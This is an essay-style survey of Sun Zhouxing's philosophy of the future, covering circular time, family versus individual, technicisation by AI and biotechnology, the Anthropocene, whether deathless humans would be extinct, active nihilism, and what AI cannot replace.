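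In *Zarathustra*, the hero and a dwarf come to a gateway with "Moment" written above it. From it, one path runs back and another forward, both for ever. The dwarf remarks that everything straight lies and that time is a circle. Zarathustra angrily tells him not to make it too easy for himself. The dwarf speaks as if he were looking at the circle from outside. For someone standing in the gateway, the thought is about what to do now, since whatever they do will return.

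Heidegger provides the other sources. In *Being and Time*, people are always ahead of themselves, concerned with what they might become and ultimately with their death, rather than living from one moment to the next. This future determines what matters to them in their past, and the two together open up the present. Heidegger later treated time and space as a single "time-space" (*Zeit-Raum*), in which things have their places before anyone measures distances.

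Someone is cooking dinner for a friend who is due at seven. By the clock it is six, and the kitchen measures ten square metres. But the cook is already thinking of the meal, which reminds her that the friend dislikes coriander and of how her mother used to make the sauce. She uses these memories to decide what to do next, so her future leads back to her past and from there to the present. Her sense of space likewise depends on what she is doing. The salt is near because she can reach it without looking, while the shop across the road is too far away now that the onions are frying. Nietzsche would also ask whether she could want this evening to recur for ever, exactly as it is.

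Sun's two main worries, nihilism and the dominance of technology, help explain why he starts here. If time is a line of progress, the present gets its worth from a future goal, and people who stop believing in the goal lose the worth of everything that was meant to lead to it. In circular time, the present does not need a future goal to justify it. Technological measurement and control depend on treating time and space as uniform quantities. A philosophy that accepted those quantities as the whole truth would have no basis for questioning technology. It would also have to leave the future to forecasters, as a part of the line not yet reached.

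There are two difficulties with this. First, the phrase "circular time" covers two different ideas. In Nietzsche's eternal recurrence everything comes back unchanged, whereas in Heidegger's *Being and Time* nothing comes back, and the future matters because a life is unfinished and will end. A philosophy of the future seems to need Heidegger's open future more than Nietzsche's repetition, though the repetition could still serve as a test of character. Second, philosophers have criticised linear time since the nineteenth century, but railways, factories and computer networks have tied daily life more tightly to the clock. Sun's cook also relies on it. It is safer to say that belief in progress has weakened than that the experience of linear time has dissolved.

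### Zhang Xianglong and the problem of the individual

Zhang Xianglong also rejected linear time, but he based his circular view of time on the family. In Wang and Wang's account, he started from parents' love for their children and the love children return. Parents and children are at different points in time, but neither can be a parent or a child without the other, so past and future generations belong to one structure. Zhang called this time "wholly cyclical" and thought it more basic than the time of a single life. He believed that almost all Western phenomenologists, who study experience as people live it, had overlooked it, though he made a partial exception for Emmanuel Levinas.

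The two men therefore took different things from Heidegger. Sun reads him together with Nietzsche, while Zhang read him together with Edmund Husserl, the founder of phenomenology. Zhang was more interested in the later Heidegger, who used the hearth as an image of being itself, than in the early Heidegger, who had counted home life among the inauthentic ways of living with others. Their practical projects also differed. Zhang proposed a protected zone where people could live by Confucian principles, and Sun helped open an art space inside a biotechnology incubator.

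Zhang divided modern society into the individual, the family and the collective, and held that the family comes first. Wang and Wang read this as an indirect criticism of Sun's individualism. Sun says that the philosophy of existence is a precondition for the philosophy of the future, because it brings individualisation, worldliness and creativity. But people begin as infants in someone else's care, not as individuals who create their own lives, and they learn from others the language in which they later think about their own existence. Someone who faces nihilism alone may also lack what could give life meaning. The criticism carries some weight because Hongjian Wang is a colleague in Sun's school and has little reason to exaggerate it.

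Sun could reply with the second item on his list, "worldliness", which means that an existing person is always already involved with things and with other people, as the cook is with her guest. An individual in this sense is not a private mind, so the charge of extreme subjectivism fails. Twofoldness also supports this reply, because it forbids reducing either the community to individuals or individuals to the community. Sun could also question whether the family is as firm a foundation as Zhang supposed. In the article on Marx, Sun argued that biotechnology is making the human body less natural. If this goes far enough, it will also affect birth and descent, and people will have to rethink the bond between parents and children.

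This answers the complaint that Sun's individual is cut off from the world, but not Zhang's point about where individuals come from. A person can be thoroughly involved with others and still owe more to some of them, such as parents, than to the rest. The three features that Sun takes from the philosophy of existence do not explain such obligations, and creating new values cannot easily replace them, since a child does not choose the people who raise it.

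## His account of technology, artificial intelligence and the human

In his 2019 article on Marx, Sun argued that AI and biotechnology, the core of modern technology, are speeding up the technicisation (技术化), or "de-naturalisation" (非自然化), of both body and mind. He expected this to produce a new kind of human being and a new civilisation before long, and thought they might come close to the society Marx had hoped for.

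Parents who choose an embryo after a genetic test decide something that used to be left to chance. A driver who always follows a navigation app never learns the layout of the city. Neither case is entirely new, since people have long changed their bodies with vaccines and their memories with writing, so dependence on tools is not enough to establish the thesis. It holds only if recent technology changes what people inherit and how they think so deeply that the old description of a human being no longer fits.

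### Marx and the technicised human

Sun linked Marx's critiques of technology and capitalism through the concept of alienated labour. In his 1844 manuscripts, Marx argued that workers who must sell their labour lose control over what they make and how they make it, so work becomes only a means of staying alive. He added in *Capital* that factory workers serve the machine instead of using it as a craftsman uses a tool. But he blamed the way owners used machines, not the machines themselves. In notebooks from 1857–58, he expected production to depend increasingly on science and less on hours worked, which could give people free time to develop their abilities.

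Sun's optimism is best read as an extension of that last idea, though this is a reconstruction. If AI does the work that people now do for wages, wage labour will end, and so alienated labour will end too.

Marx would have asked who owned the AI. If a few companies do, people whose work has been automated will have free time but no income. Sun's link between capital and technology raises this problem, yet he treats technology as primary when he describes the coming civilisation as one defined by modern technology. The word "de-naturalisation" is also hard to reconcile with Marx, whose 1844 manuscripts call communism a completed naturalism that will end the conflict between humanity and nature. Technicised people might escape drudgery and still be further from nature than before. Sun's "might" allows for this, since a society can come close to Marx's ideal in one respect but not another.

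Wei Meng and Ma Delin, two philosophers in Xi'an, doubt that technology has changed people so much yet. Their paper *An Investigation of Cyborg's Survival from the Perspective of Technological Phenomenology* traces three stages since 2000 in the merging of people with their devices. Through internet platforms, people first came to think of themselves as merged with their devices. Mobile devices then made this merging an everyday matter, and now humans and machines are beginning to work together as more equal partners. Wei and Ma conclude that none of this has fundamentally changed daily life, and that the "posthuman era" has not arrived.

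They do not discuss Sun, and his thesis is partly a forecast, so he and they could both be right. They also share his fear of nihilism, warning that enthusiasm for technology can turn a person's world into a set of images and make everyone's way of life the same. Their remedies, which include deeper attention to media and "slowing down", are gentler than anything Sun takes from Nietzsche.

### The Anthropocene

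*The Philosophy of the Anthropocene* (2020) consists of twelve lectures on "Technology and the Future". "Anthropocene" is a proposed name for the period in which human activity leaves traces in the Earth's geology. Wang and Wang treat "philosophy of the Anthropocene" as another name for Sun's philosophy of the future.

According to Jiang's review in *Xinmin Weekly*, Sun began by distinguishing two Chinese terms that people often confuse, 人类纪 (the "human period") and 人类世 (the Anthropocene). Geologists divide time into periods (纪), and periods into epochs (世). The present period is the Quaternary, which some would rename 人类纪 because humans appeared during it. Its latest epoch, the Holocene, began 11,700 years ago at the end of the last ice age. The Anthropocene would be a new epoch after the Holocene. Sun traced the idea to the Russian geologist Aleksei Pavlov in 1922, before the chemist Paul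 Crutzen made the word popular in 2000.

Sun listed six signs that the new epoch had begun:

- radioactive elements from bombs, nuclear power stations and leaking waste
- carbon dioxide from fossil fuels
- the mass use of concrete, plastics and aluminium
- the reshaping of the Earth's surface since industrialisation
- higher nitrogen levels, caused by fertilisers among other things
- the greenhouse effect

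Sun thought that Pavlov could already have noticed the carbon dioxide and the new materials, but not the radioactivity. The list is geologically imprecise. The greenhouse effect is largely a consequence of the carbon dioxide rather than a separate sign, and geologists need a marker that appears in layers all over the world at the same date to define an epoch. Fallout from nuclear tests fits that requirement best.

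A working group of geologists proposed that the Anthropocene begin in the early 1950s, with plutonium from fallout in the mud of Crawford Lake in Canada as the reference point. The responsible subcommission rejected the proposal in March 2024 by twelve votes to four, and the International Union of Geological Sciences upheld the result. The Holocene therefore officially continues, although the union expects people to keep using "Anthropocene" for human impact on the planet. The decision does little to weaken Sun's book because, according to Jiang, he considered "technology and the future" an urgent problem whichever epoch this is.

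### From virtual money to virtual humans

Sun approached the future of the human through money, drawing on the German sociologist Georg Simmel, author of *The Philosophy of Money* (1900). In Jiang's summary, gold and other metal coins were a virtual form of goods, paper notes were a virtual form of coins, and online trading systems and virtual currencies have now made paper money virtual. In the process, money has turned every kind of value into a quantity. Sun then asked whether human beings will become virtual too.

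Money could move from one material to another because it does not depend on any particular material. A banknote works as well as a coin if the shopkeeper accepts it. A person could move in the same way only if everything that matters about a person is information that can be transferred to a new carrier. The history of money gives no reason to believe this, so the comparison does not answer Sun's question, though the question is a good one. A weaker version of the comparison is easier to defend, because employers, insurers and platforms already deal with people largely through scores and records, and for many purposes they give the record more weight than the person.

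Sun also drew on *How the Enlightenment Ends*, a 2018 essay in *The Atlantic* by the former US secretary of state Henry Kissinger. Kissinger worried that AI might produce unintended results, that it might achieve its intended goals but change human thinking and values in the process, and that it might reach the right answer without being able to explain how. The second worry is the closest to Sun's, since it describes the technicisation of the mind. Engineers might one day fix the other two problems, but a machine that worked perfectly could still change the people who rely on it, and they would then judge the change by their new values.

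Kissinger feared it would be too late if philosophy and the humanities did not advance before AI reached a certain level. Sun did not think AI was near that level. He used a common scale on which "weak" AI handles particular tasks, "strong" AI matches humans generally and "super" AI surpasses them. He classed the AI of the time as weak, far from strong, and said it had already set off a somewhat panicky debate.

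That judgement is now out of date. In July 2025, language models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, enough for a gold medal.

### Would deathless humans be extinct?

The most striking claim in Jiang's review is that if humans ever use AI to become deathless, humanity will in effect have died out. Jiang follows it with a prediction by the physicist Stephen Hawking that robots will destroy humanity within a century. Hawking was more cautious in his best-known remarks, saying in 2014 that full AI "could" end the human race and in 2015 that computers would overtake humans within a hundred years. Destruction by robots also differs from the outcome Sun describes, in which humans get the deathlessness they wanted.

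Jiang gives Sun's conclusion without an argument for it, so the following reconstruction relies on the two philosophers Sun has translated most. In lectures from around 1950, Heidegger called human beings "the mortals". He thought that animals merely perish, whereas humans can die, because they live with their own death ahead of them. If being human means living this way, then a being that cannot die is not human, however much of a human life it remembers. If everyone became such a being, no humans would be left, even though nobody had died.

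A second argument about endless life draws on Nietzsche. At the start of *Thus Spoke Zarathustra*, Zarathustra warns a crowd about the "last man", who wants comfort and has given up all striving. He says that the last man lives longest, and later in the book he teaches people to die at the right time. On this view, people choose endless life once they no longer want anything beyond staying alive.

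Nietzsche's idea of the last man does not imply human extinction, since the last man, though contemptible, is still human. Heidegger's account does imply it, but only because his definition of the human already includes mortality. A biologist would not call the species extinct if people lived for thousands of years and still had children. Sun needs a reason to prefer Heidegger's definition to the biologist's.

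The claim also depends on what "deathless" means. Suppose medicine abolished ageing and kept everyone's yearly risk of death at one in 2,000, roughly that of a young adult in a rich country. Half of people would die within about 1,400 years, and fewer than one in a hundred would reach 10,000. They would still be mortal in Heidegger's sense, because for him death is a possibility at every moment, not just an event at the end of old age. They might fear accidents more than people do now, because they would have more to lose.

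Even people who could never die would keep some of what Heidegger valued in a finite life. He pointed out in *Being and Time* that choosing one possibility means giving up others. Someone who spends a daughter's childhood at sea cannot have it back, even with a million more years to live. The English philosopher Bernard Williams was less hopeful. "The Makropulos Case" (1973) discusses a woman in an opera based on a play by Karel Čapek. She has been 42 for three hundred years and is bored to the point of coldness. Williams argued that an endless life would either exhaust the desires that make someone who they are, or change them until the life was no longer that person's. If he was right, immortality would be a misfortune for each person who had it, though the woman in the opera is still recognisably human.

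Sun's claim is most convincing when deathlessness means copying a mind into a computer, the case closest to his question about virtual humans. If the copy is a new being that merely has the dead person's memories, then everyone who uses this method dies. A world containing only copies would then have lost its humans in the ordinary sense of the word, so the claim would not need a special definition of "human". Philosophers have long disputed whether a copy is the same person, and Heidegger's account of mortality does not settle the question.

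Many supporters of such technology would accept that humans as we know them might disappear, but would not call it a loss. *超人類、後人類與人的可能異化* ("Transhumans, posthumans and the possible alienation of the human"), a June 2023 article in the Hong Kong journal *Twenty-First Century*, compares two such movements. Transhumanists, who are heirs of humanism, want to improve human beings through technology. Posthumanists reject the idea that humans are the centre of things and stress their kinship with other species. Both regard present human nature as a starting point or a passing stage. Zarathustra likewise calls man a bridge and not a goal, so Sun cannot take Nietzsche's side and also treat the end of the present human as bad in itself, and he has to show that what comes next is worse.

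According to the same article, only a small group at the very top longs to move to other planets or into virtual worlds. If immortality also came to the rich first, two kinds of people would live side by side for a long time, rather than humanity going extinct, and the political questions would be the ones Marx raised.

### The hopeful view and the dark one

Sun probably held the hopeful view of his 2019 article and the darker view of his 2020 book at the same time. He put the book together from talks he had given over several years, so its later date does not show that he changed his mind.

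The two claims are compatible as predictions. Technology could produce a new kind of human who lives in something like Marx's society, and the old kind could disappear in the process. But Sun's view of this outcome raises a difficulty. Marx wanted to free factory workers, or at least their descendants. If those who live in the free society are no longer human, humanity has been replaced rather than freed. Sun could avoid this difficulty by welcoming technicisation while it relieves people of labour and objecting once it removes their mortality. His twofoldness would favour some such limit but does not determine where it should be.

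Zhaonong Wang discussed this side of the book in a 2024 review in *Eksistenz*, "Technological Domination and the Twofold of Human Existence". In their later article, Wang and Wang describe both the individual's creative experience, which matters so much to Sun, and family life in Zhang Xianglong's philosophy as resistance to a technologised society. This reading leaves little room for Sun's hope that technology would bring Marx's society closer.

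### Active nihilism as a way to live

*The Reasons for an Active Life* is about what people should do in the meantime. It collects seven short essays in 218 pages and appeared in December 2023, though it is often cited as a 2024 book. It is classified as futurology in the library record at Chongqing Technology and Business University. According to the record's summary, AI, genetic technology and big-data surveillance have shaken people's values, technology rules their lives, and nihilism is the symptom of the age. The remedy it gives is Nietzsche's active nihilism, and it ends with the claim that an active life is worthwhile whether the world is good or not.

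Most reasons for living actively depend on an outcome, such as a better society or a reward in heaven, and they no longer hold once that outcome seems unlikely. Active nihilism starts from the loss of such guarantees, so bad news about technology cannot refute it. This helps explain how Sun could hold a hopeful view and a dark one together, since his advice is the same in either case.

A translator whose publisher now uses AI could respond in three ways. She could sink into distraction, which Nietzsche would call passive nihilism. She could insist that her work is as valuable as ever because society needs human translators, and hope that this stays true. Or she could admit that nobody needs her to translate, and continue because she wants to spend her life wrestling with difficult sentences. This last response is the active one, but it demands a lot of her and does not provide an income.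 An attitude can help a person bear the rule of technology, but dealing with surveillance and unemployment also requires laws and institutions, and active nihilism provides no guidance on these.

Sun means more by "active nihilism" than Nietzsche did. In his notebooks of 1887, Nietzsche wrote that active nihilism reaches its greatest strength as a violent force of destruction, and he did not present it as a settled way of life. The stages are clearer in *Zarathustra*, where the spirit first becomes a camel, which carries the weight of old commands, then a lion, which can win its freedom from them but cannot yet create new values, and finally a child, which can create them. The active life Sun recommends needs the child's ability to create values as well as the lion's freedom. "Active nihilism" is therefore a slightly misleading name for it, though the name does signal that the old certainties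 are not coming back.

Heidegger's objection to Nietzsche's remedy also applies here, since people who redesign their own genes could claim to be creating themselves. Nietzsche's idea of the last man provides part of an answer, because someone who changes their body to be safe and comfortable for ever is not creating new values. But this does not cover people who want new senses or abilities out of curiosity and daring, and Sun would need another reason to object to them.

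### What AI leaves over

Sun's more recent public statements have turned from what AI will do to humans to what it cannot take from them. In a piece that Sina News reposted on 6 July 2026, he considers whether AI will replace people. It opens with forecasts that it says the consultancy McKinsey made the previous year: AI will automate 60–70% of current work and gradually take over half of all jobs. These look like figures from McKinsey's 2023 report on generative AI, so the piece may well date from 2024. But McKinsey was writing about tasks and working hours, and a job can survive when many of its tasks are automated.

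Sun gave a more definite answer in his keynote at Fudan University in the summer of 2026. As Sun, Li and Wang reported, he asked whether there is an area that AI cannot enter, its "last remainder". He borrowed his answer from Miguel Nicolelis, a neuroscientist known for connecting brains to machines, who distinguishes Shannon information from Gödel information.

Shannon information is named after the American engineer Claude Shannon, who showed in 1948 how to measure it. A message that halves the number of equally likely possibilities carries one bit, so naming one card out of 32 takes five bits, whatever the cards mean to the players. Gödel information, by contrast, belongs to continuous processes in a living body, where electrical and chemical changes affect one another. Sun called it the information of lived experience and gave art, philosophy and non-technical knowledge as examples. He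 regarded the distinction as the best defence of natural humanity that science had produced.

The name suggests a proof that does not exist. In 1931 the logician Kurt Gödel showed that any consistent formal system rich enough for arithmetic contains true statements that it cannot prove. Some philosophers have concluded that human minds can do what no machine can, but this would require people to know that their own reasoning is consistent, which Gödel's theorem does not show. The theorem is not about living tissue either. Continuity is also not a clear barrier. Shannon himself helped to show that a continuous signal can be rebuilt exactly from separate samples if it contains no frequencies above a known limit, which is why digital recordings of music are possible.

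A better defence of Sun's distinction is that a computer can model a process without undergoing it. A simulated storm does not make anything wet, and a perfect model of grief might not feel grief. If so, lived experience could still distinguish people from AI even if AI equalled them in everything they produce. But this argument supports less than Sun's examples suggest. It would show that a machine does not experience writing a poem, but not that it cannot write one, or write philosophy that people learn from. The argument could still give the translator a reason to go on, since she values the experience of the work.

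The keynote also changes what Sun's view of deathlessness implies. In 2020 he seemed to treat mortality as the decisive feature of humans, but in 2026 he gives that role to having a living body that experiences things. A person whose body never aged would still have such experience and so count as human by the later standard. A mind copied into a computer would not count as human by either standard. Sun has not said that he gave up the earlier claim, and he could hold that humans need both features.

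According to the newspaper's short account, Sun ended by saying that humanity must move from a "dual system" to a "triple system" (从二元制走向三元制). The account does not name the three parts. If he meant a change in his own method, it would be a large one, because he had called thinking in twos indispensable in *The Reasons for an Active Life*. He may only have meant that society must now make room for a third kind of member alongside the existing two.
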